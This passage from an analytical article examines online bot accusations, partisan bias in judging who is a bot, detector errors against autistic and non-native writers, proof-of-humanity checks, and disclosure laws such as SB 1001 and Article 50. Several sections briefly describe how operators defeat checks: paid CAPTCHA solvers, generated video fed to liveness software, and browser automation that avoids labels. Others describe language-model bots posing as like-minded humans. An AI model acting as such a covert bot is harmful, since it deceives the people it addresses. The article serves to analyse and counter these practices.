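*You are a Bot!* analyzed 22.3 million English-language Twitter replies containing the word "bot", posted between 2007 and 2022. The researchers labeled 2,000 by hand, trained a language model to recognize accusations, and found about nine million accusations. On average, 17 percent of each year's replies accused somebody of being a bot before 2017, compared with 46 percent from 2017 on.

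The meaning of "bot" changed at about the same time. The researchers used software that places words near one another if people use them in similar contexts. Up to 2016, the nearest words to "bot" included "software", "script" and "program". From 2017, they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and later "russian" and "chinese". People accused of being bots in the early years had often posted repetitive greetings or a company's standard reply to complaints. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of accusations concerned political subjects such as vaccines and the US election. Most of the other seven consisted of people calling each other bots.

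Botometer scores suggest the same change. Among 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused directly, those accused up to 2016 scored much higher than those accused later. However, the researchers scored the accounts years after many of the accusations, and Gallwitz and Kreil found many long-silent accounts among the people Botometer wrongly flagged. Accounts accused earlier had more time to fall silent, which could explain part of the difference. From 2017, the number of people who accused an account had a correlation of only 0.08 with its Botometer score.

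Among 1,540 pairs of American users, most accusations of being a bot went from left-leaning to right-leaning accounts. *You are a Bot!* also summarizes a study by Halperin of 525 comments on Israeli politicians' Facebook posts before the 2019 election, in which partisan commenters used "bot" to belittle right-wing people. Neither result shows whether the left accuses more readily or the right had more bots. In *The bot scare*, Kazemi (2019) objected to the use of "bot" as an insult and to conspiracy theorists' misuse of Hamilton 68, a public dashboard of supposed propaganda bots, to support almost any claim.

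### Partisan judgment

A person who types "you're a bot" in an argument may not mean it literally, so researchers have also asked people for their judgments in private. Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023), in *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, ran four studies with 1,986 Americans. In one, 491 people rated eight tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot):

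| Tweets | Democrats' average rating | Republicans' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| Conservative | 4.39 | 3.82 |

Republicans and Democrats each rated the other side's tweets as more bot-like than that side did. The gaps are nearly half a standard deviation, so about 63 percent of the time, a randomly chosen Republican would rate the liberal tweets as more bot-like than a randomly chosen Democrat would. Everyone saw the same tweets, so the gaps must come from differences between the readers, but they don't show which party was more accurate.

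In another study, 498 people rated tweets from the Internet Research Agency as more bot-like than tweets by ordinary users (4.26 versus 3.29). The partisan gap in ratings was about 0.3 for both kinds of tweets. Schweitzer and colleagues call the agency's tweets bot tweets, but the agency relied heavily on paid writers, so the study is better evidence about recognizing propaganda than about recognizing automation.

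Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021), in *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, showed 151 Americans 24 invented Twitter profiles with ten posts each. Participants rated each profile from 0 (bot) to 100 (human):

| How the team designed the profile to look | Profile shares the reader's politics | Profile opposes them | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a bot | 39.7 | 31.6 | 0.38 |
| Ambiguous | 57.4 | 52.4 | 0.28 |
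| Like a human | 76.6 | 70.4 | 0.30 |

Politics shifted ratings of human-like, ambiguous and bot-like profiles by five to eight points, although the team had expected it to affect only the ambiguous ones. Ratings of human-like and bot-like profiles differed by about 38 points, so participants still relied mostly on visible signs such as how often an account posted.

When the analysis included participants' age, media habits and knowledge of bots, the overall effect of politics was no longer significant. That result is weaker than it sounds, because such an analysis can estimate the effect for an imaginary participant who scores zero on every trait, including age, instead of for the average one. The bias was stronger among people who already knew about social bots and those who spent more time on social media. Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that these participants used "bot" to express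 disagreement, which would make some of the ratings insults too.

The University of Duisburg-Essen (2021) announced that participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm opinions they already held. But the participants judged the profiles by eye, and the paper raises this use of software only as a possibility for future research.

*Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) reports that people also expect the danger from bots to be on the opposing political side. In a survey of 452 Twitter users, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that operators create bots to influence Democrats. In an experiment with 619 people, partisanship distorted participants' ability to identify bots and their intentions to interact with them.

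A small bias can produce such beliefs by itself. Suppose that 5 percent of accounts on each side are bots, and that a reader can tell bots from people about as well as the LinkedIn readers recognized AI-altered posts (d′ = 0.7). Suppose also that the reader needs somewhat less evidence to call an opponent a bot than an ally, with a cutoff (c) of 0.5 for opponents and 0.9 for allies. This difference is about as large as the partisan gaps in these experiments.

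| | Accounts that agree with the reader | Accounts that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bots that the reader catches | 29% | 44% |
| People whom the reader calls bots | 11% | 20% |
| All accounts that the reader calls bots | 11% | 21% |

The reader would conclude that opponents are about twice as likely as allies to be bots, although both groups contain the same share of bots. The reader would also miss more bots among allies than among opponents.

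### What happens after people look for bots

Searching for bots can itself make people more suspicious. For *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, 964 people judged 20 real Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, without learning whether they were right. They answered the same questions before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of social media accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
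| Confidence in recognizing bots (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Perceived influence of bots on other people (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Perceived influence of bots on oneself (1–5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Share wanting the strictest regulation (656 people) | 27.1% | 38.6% |

The experiment had no control group, so some of these changes could come from answering the same questions twice. The researchers say participants overestimated the number of bots, but they compare the estimates with disputed figures for Twitter, while participants were asked about social media in general. Participants who had just seen 10 bot-like profiles out of 20 also had some reason to raise their estimates, though the mixture was artificial.

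The loss of confidence may have been an improvement, since confidence before the task explained less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy, and participants whose confidence rose during the task did worse. People who lost confidence, or who came to think that bots influenced others more, tended to want stricter rules, although all the measured factors together explained only about 3 percent of the change in support for such rules. The researchers warn policymakers to be careful with polls on the subject, because a few minutes with suspicious profiles can change people's answers.

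### Whom people and software wrongly flag

Software can also mistake people for machines, and it may do so more often with some groups than with others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* tested a text detector on 59,947 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9 percent of the posts by likely autistic writers as AI-generated, compared with 1.5 percent of the others. After adjustment for length and other features, the odds of a flag were 25 percent higher for the autistic forums. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 percent, and the odds were 50 percent higher.

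The gap is small and comes from a single detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize the output of GPT-2, so it is weak evidence about current detectors. The researchers also inferred who was autistic from where people posted, and some of the later posts may have been AI-written. They expected predictable wording to explain the gap, since detectors tend to flag it, but the posts from the autistic forums were no more predictable than the others.

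For people who post often, the detector's overall error rate matters more than the gap between the forums. If its mistakes were independent, someone who wrote 50 long posts would have a 62 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in the autistic forums and a 53 percent chance in the general forums.

People writing in a second language may be at greater risk. According to the same paper, Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that several popular detectors were more likely to flag text by non-native English writers, whose wording is often more predictable. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, replied that in its own tests the difference appeared only in texts under its 300-word minimum. Most social media posts are shorter than that, so the reply offers little reassurance about them.

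In a 2023 survey, 10 percent of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to say so. Nobody checked these reports. A professor accused of using AI to write emails thought that being autistic had prompted the accusation.

People who hide their identity can look fake for ordinary reasons. CNN reported signs that the Twitter account @2020fight was not genuine, including a profile photo of a Brazilian model. Disinformation researchers writing in HuffPost confirmed that the photo was borrowed but found some evidence that the user was real. They pointed out that millions of sincere people use other people's pictures. Twitter also told users not to assume that an account with a strange name is a bot.

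### Judges and judged

The accused professor shows how easily people change places in Turing's game, since professors also spend much of their time deciding whether students wrote their own essays. Collins (2026) argues in *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* that ordinary people now play all three roles. They are the interrogator when they wonder whether a message came from a person, the machine when they pass off generated text as their own, and the human player when others compare their honest work with a machine's.

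Collins, an anthropologist, collected about 15,400 Reddit posts and comments from forums on work, university teaching and dating, then sorted the main topics by whether the use of AI deceived anyone and whether the result seemed authentic. Collins classed men's use of a chatbot to write their messages to women as deceptive, and practicing conversation with a chatbot as artificial but not deceptive.

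The posts illustrate the positions but can't show how common they are. Collins used judgment to place the topics in the scheme, and two of the three forums attract people with complaints. Few of the topics concern social bots directly, but the argument applies well to them. The human player in Turing's game agrees to five minutes of questioning, whereas people on social media never agreed to be questioned, and any stranger can demand proof that they are human at any time.

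### Trust, and the case for suspicion

People take a message much less seriously when they believe a bot wrote it. Schweitzer and colleagues showed 500 people a tweet praising a politician from the other party and randomly told each person that a human or a bot had posted it. On seven-point scales, the "human" tweet averaged 3.02 for trust and 3.50 for how seriously it deserved to be taken, compared with 1.72 and 2.12 for the "bot" tweet. The bot group had also seen the tweet repeated in a burst of identical ones, which may account for some of the difference.

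Discounting what a real bot says is sensible, but readers who wrongly suspect a person of being a bot will presumably discount that person just as heavily. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, even a vague possibility of AI led people to judge senders more harshly. Neither experiment measured whether people post less after someone calls them a bot. *You are a Bot!* recommends research on how such accusations affect the accused.

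Some suspicion is still useful. Judges in most experiments lean toward answering "human", so they miss many bots. If the reader in the earlier example applied the more suspicious cutoff to 100 friendly accounts, five of them bots, they would catch about one more bot and wrongly suspect about nine more people. That could be worthwhile if the reader only checks an account before sending it money, but not if they report or insult everyone they suspect. Readers can also doubt that 5,000 likes came from 5,000 people without accusing any particular person.

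Wischnewski (2022), in *Misinformation on social media*, argues that suspicion protects people even when it is partisan. In an experiment with 223 American Twitter users, participants rarely wanted to follow, repost or answer accounts with opposing politics, however human the accounts looked. They were more willing to engage with accounts that shared their politics, but much less so if those accounts looked automated. The University of Duisburg-Essen said in its announcement that few users were therefore likely to fall for bots in direct contact, because few bots both seemed human and agreed with them.

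That argument was reasonable in 2021, but a language model can now supply both qualities. An operator can instruct a bot to share its target's politics, and a reader who mainly suspects opponents would be slow to question it.

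## Can proof of humanity or disclosure replace guessing?

Readers don't have to guess which accounts are bots if people prove that they are human or bots declare that they are bots. Looking for coordination between accounts requires neither proof nor disclosure, but it misses a bot that works alone.

### Puzzles

"CAPTCHA" stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The test works only as long as there is a task that most people can do and software can't.

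Distorted text was such a task for about a decade. In 2014, Google reported that its software could read even the hardest examples 99.8 percent of the time. Searles and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve the kinds of puzzles popular websites use. They read distorted text correctly 50 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the type, and took 9 to 15 seconds. The two results come from different puzzles, but they suggest that a site relying on distorted text would turn away a larger share of people than of programs.

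Puzzles that ask users to pick out traffic lights or bicycles are also weak evidence that a user is human. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner and colleagues solved every such puzzle with image-recognition software. They also found that Google's service relies heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history, so it partly tests whether the visitor's browser looks unusual.

Even a puzzle that no software could solve would not keep bots out, because operators can pay people to solve it. Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010 that a thousand solutions cost about a dollar. X still uses puzzles, and under its policy on fake accounts, *Authenticity* (2025), it may lock a suspicious account until the user solves one or supplies more information, such as a phone number.

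### Showing a face or a finger

Liveness detection tests whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is physically present (Rijo, *Explaining liveness detection*, 2026). An attacker can hold a photograph or mask up to the camera, or bypass the camera and feed a generated video straight to the software. The best-known testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107, covers only the first kind of attack.

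X introduced a liveness check in October 2026. The company says it may send one to accounts with "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026) reports that the user must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint locks. X has also announced a version in which the user waves a hand at the camera.

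Because the check comes after a detector flags an account, it can correct the detector's mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, a detector flags 90 of 100 bots and 495 of 9,900 people. Suspending every flagged account would remove more than five people for every bot. If the platform instead sends each flagged account a check that 98 percent of the people and 10 percent of the bots pass, 81 bots and about ten people fail. If it suspends only those accounts, 89 percent of them are bots. But if operators complete the check for 90 percent of their flagged bots, only nine bots fail, along with the same ten or so people.

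Operators could often have a person pass the checks for their bots. At a minute per check, one person could do this for 1,000 bots in about 17 hours. Face ID and Touch ID make the match on the device and don't send the face or fingerprint to the site, so by themselves they can't reveal that the same finger approved 50 accounts. A selfie video could reveal a repeated face if the platform compared videos. A wave of the hand is less intrusive, as Hutchinson notes, but much less useful for spotting the same person twice.

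Reddit announced similar checks in March 2026. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the site will send them to "fishy" accounts in rare cases and may restrict those that fail. Reddit is starting with Face ID and passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a device that the owner unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. In an interview quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026), chief executive Steve Huffman said that Face ID and Touch ID "actually require a human presence". In its announcement, however, the company conceded that a passkey does not prove individuality, or anything beyond "a human probably did something", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*.

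Some checks test whether a person owns an account, not whether the account is automated. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* describes software that compares a video selfie with the photos on a Facebook or Instagram profile. This helps against hijackers but not against a bot operator who opened the account.

| Check | What passing it shows | What remains unknown |
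|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Someone or something solved it | Whether that was a person |
| Phone number | The user can receive messages there | How many numbers the user has |
| Passkey, Face ID or Touch ID | A person probably unlocked a device | How many accounts that person has |
| Selfie video | A face appeared that looked live | Whether software generated it |
| Government ID | The user has a real person's document | Whether the document is the user's own |

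None of these checks shows who writes an account's later posts. Someone can pass a check and then let a language model run the account. Reddit accepts part of this limitation. Huffman said that using AI to write is part of how people will communicate, and that the aim is to have a live human behind each account. A cyborg account whose owner uses AI to draft posts would therefore pass.

### Personhood credentials

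A stronger form of proof would also limit how many accounts one person can have. Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a digital credential that shows its holder is a person without showing which one. It could work as follows:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office or a company. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, for instance by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris.
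2. The applicant's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials.
3. When the person joins a site, the phone proves that it holds the secret key for some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
4. The phone also gives the site a pseudonym that it computes from the secret key and the site's name.
5. The site checks whether it has seen the pseudonym before, and refuses to open more accounts than it allows per person.

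The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The fourth can use a hash function H, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse:

N = H(k, s),

where k is the secret key, s is the site's name and N is the pseudonym. The same person always has the same N on one site, so the site can count accounts. On another site s is different, so N is different too, and the two sites can't tell from the pseudonyms that they have the same user. The issuer knows who received a credential but can't tell where anyone used it, even if it compares records with the sites.

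World ID, a service from a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, uses iris scans to verify that users are human. Huffman mentioned it as an option for Reddit because it keeps account information, usage data and identity separate.

Credentials would do more to prevent faked consensus than to prevent automation. If a site allowed one account per credential, one operator would need four other people's credentials to supply the five endorsements in the earlier example. But five people could still each use software to post.

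### Objections to proof

The most practical objection to proof of humanity is that people will sell it. Accounts that have passed a check are worth buying, and X forbids trading accounts. FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ* says the gaming platform makes suspicious users scan their faces again because some people buy pre-verified profiles.

Selling is less of a problem for credentials than for accounts, because each person has only one credential to sell. If credentials cost $20 each and a site allowed one account per credential, an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would need 1,000 sellers and $20,000. Having 1,000 puzzles solved costs about a dollar. The operator's cost falls if a site allows more accounts per person. X lets a user run up to ten accounts for different purposes, and at ten per credential the operator would need only 100 sellers and $2,000.

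That allowance lets a teacher, for example, keep one account under their own name and another for discussing an illness. A limit of one account per person would force many people to choose between such uses, so a site has to give up some protection against sybils to allow both.

Privacy and resistance to resale also conflict. FACEIT can detect a buyer by checking whether the new face matches the original one. A system that keeps no record of faces can't do this. It can make credentials expire so that buyers have to pay again, but then honest holders have to renew theirs too.

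Critics of biometric checks point out that people can't replace a face or an iris after a leak the way they can replace a password. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World, then called Worldcoin, to stop collecting biometric data in the country. Services could keep the biometric data on the user's own device, as Face ID does, but then nobody could check whether a person had enrolled twice. They could instead check official documents, but Reddit calls this its least private and least preferred option, although the UK and Australia require such checks in some cases.

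Checks also exclude people. Google's selfie-video check requires a mobile device with a camera and makes users wait 30 days after two failed attempts (*Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*). Hundreds of millions of people worldwide have no official ID. Even rare failures add up. Ten people failed in the example of 10,000 accounts, and the same rate on a platform with 500 million accounts would mean about half a million failures. Platforms can reduce the harm by offering several kinds of check and a human appeal, but each added option gives operators another one to attack.

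### Bots that declare themselves

Labels avoid these problems because people don't have to prove they are human. Twitter began testing a label for automated accounts in September 2021 and opened it to all bot operators in February 2022, according to Engadget's *All Twitter bot accounts can now include a label* (2022). The operator turns on the label, which names the human-run account behind the bot.

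The rules have since become stricter. X now requires automated accounts that use its API to carry the label, say in their profiles that they are bots and who runs them, and stop contacting anyone who asks them to. They may reply only to users who engaged with them first. AI-written replies need X's prior approval, and even approved bots may not impersonate humans. A language-model bot that argues with strangers would therefore break the rules even if it carried the label.

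X's label for automated accounts is ambiguous. *About automated account labels* says that a labeled account is not "human-run", while X's guide to profile labels says that it posts automated content "not produced by a human". A newspaper's automated feed fits the first description but not the second, because journalists wrote the headlines.

A missing label is a bigger difficulty, because it could mean that a person runs the account or that a bot's operator ignored the rules. Whether operators comply depends largely on what they gain when a bot passes as human. The operator of a weather feed gains nothing, so even a small benefit is enough to encourage labeling. Twitter offered one by exempting labeled bots from its audits, according to Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot will automatically exempt it from audits*. But suppose a scammer earns $200 from each account that passes as human,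 the platform catches half of the accounts, and a replacement costs $5. The expected penalty for hiding is $2.50 per account, and a replacement would have to cost more than $400 before labeling became the better choice.

Labels therefore identify the harmless bots but not the deceptive ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots and 400 of them declare it. Only 100 of the remaining 9,600 accounts are bots, about 1 percent instead of 5, which is an improvement for readers. But if the platform runs the earlier detector on the unlabeled accounts, it still wrongly flags 475 people, and the share of flagged accounts that are bots falls from 49 to 16 percent.

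A platform can most easily enforce labels on bots that use its official API. Bots made with one of X's newer developer tools have no password, so an operator can control them only through the API, and they carry a label reading "Automated by @owner" from the start. An operator can avoid this by having software control an ordinary web browser. X threatens permanent suspension for that, but has to detect it first.

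Reddit is also labeling bots itself. Since March 31, 2026, accounts that use automation in permitted ways have carried an "[App]" label, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit notifies accounts it has identified as automated and asks developers to register the rest. It also says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but that figure doesn't show how many covert bots Reddit misses. Hutchinson notes that various reports suggest X's bot problem has worsened under Musk.

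### What the law requires

California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, took effect on July 1, 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or "to influence a vote in an election". An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person, which would leave out many cyborg accounts. The law places no duty on platforms.

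To win a case, the state would have to find the operator and prove an intent to deceive. The law appears to have led to few, if any, public cases.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it requires disclosure whatever the bot's purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies and people who provide AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" must design them so that those persons "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". They are exempt where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The information must be "clear and distinguishable" and must come no later than the first interaction.

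Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Article 50(4) requires those who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text is exempt from disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed other parts of the Act but kept that date (law firm COBALT, 2026). Only the marking duty in Article 50(2) was delayed, and only for systems already on the market by August 2. That delay ended on December 2, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so the whole article now applies.

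The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, list AI bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. They exclude simple rule-based programs and cases where a person passes on what an AI system wrote. Under the guidelines, a system must also disclose what it is when someone asks, so a compliant bot would fail the Turing test as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine. The guidelines exempt systems built solely for research into whether people can tell machines from humans, since labeling the machine would invalidate the test.

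The two laws treat the kinds of account in this subject quite differently:

| Account | SB 1001 | Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feed of weather forecasts | Not covered, since it misleads nobody | Not covered |
| Rule-based botnet posing as voters to sway an election | Covered | Not covered, since it isn't an AI system |
| Language-model bot posing as a voter to win votes | Covered | Covered |
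| Language-model bot arguing about films | Not covered | Covered |
| Person who reads and then posts AI-written replies | Not covered | Not covered |
| Person who approves hundreds of AI replies unread | Unclear | Probably covered, since the guidelines require proper review |

X's "automated" label might not satisfy Article 50. The guidelines reject ambiguous signals, such as calling a system an "assistant", and "automated" also covers feeds that use no AI.

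Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and four months is too short to judge how well they do it. The fines are a serious threat to a company that sells chatbots under its own name, but a covert operator with a one-in-a-million chance of being identified faces an expected fine of €15. Platforms that only carry other people's AI content are not responsible for it under the article, though the guidelines encourage them to preserve labels.

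The article could still hinder covert operators indirectly, because it also binds the companies whose AI systems they use. If a commercial system discloses that it is an AI, the operator has to get around that feature or switch to a model they can modify. The Act doesn't exempt open-source systems from Article 50, but nobody can stop an operator from removing a disclosure feature on their own computer.

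### Do labels change what readers do?

Labels can have a large effect on whether people deal with a machine. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as skilled workers, but purchases fell by about 80 percent when the chatbot identified itself before the conversation. In a repeated game where two players could cooperate or cheat, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found that bots were better than people at getting human partners to cooperate, but lost that advantage when the partners knew they were playing with bots. These results also suggest that a dishonest operator could lose sales or cooperation by complying with a disclosure rule.

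Labels seem to have less effect on how persuasive an argument is. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. They told some readers that an AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

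That appears to conflict with Schweitzer and colleagues' finding that people trusted a tweet much less if they thought a bot had posted it. But the tweet only praised a politician, so its effect depended on who posted it, whereas the policy messages gave reasons that readers could weigh. A label should therefore work better against fake endorsements than against a bot that argues well. According to Twitter's *The secret world of good bots*, however, people found content more trustworthy when they knew more about who was sharing it, including whether the account was automated. The company called this research preliminary, and it may apply mainly to useful bots.

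All these experiments made sure that people received the disclosure. In a feed, readers can easily miss a small label, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that people stop paying attention to notices they see too often. If only a fifth of the customers in the sales experiment had noticed the disclosure, and the rest had behaved as if there were none, purchases would have fallen by about 16 percent instead of 80.
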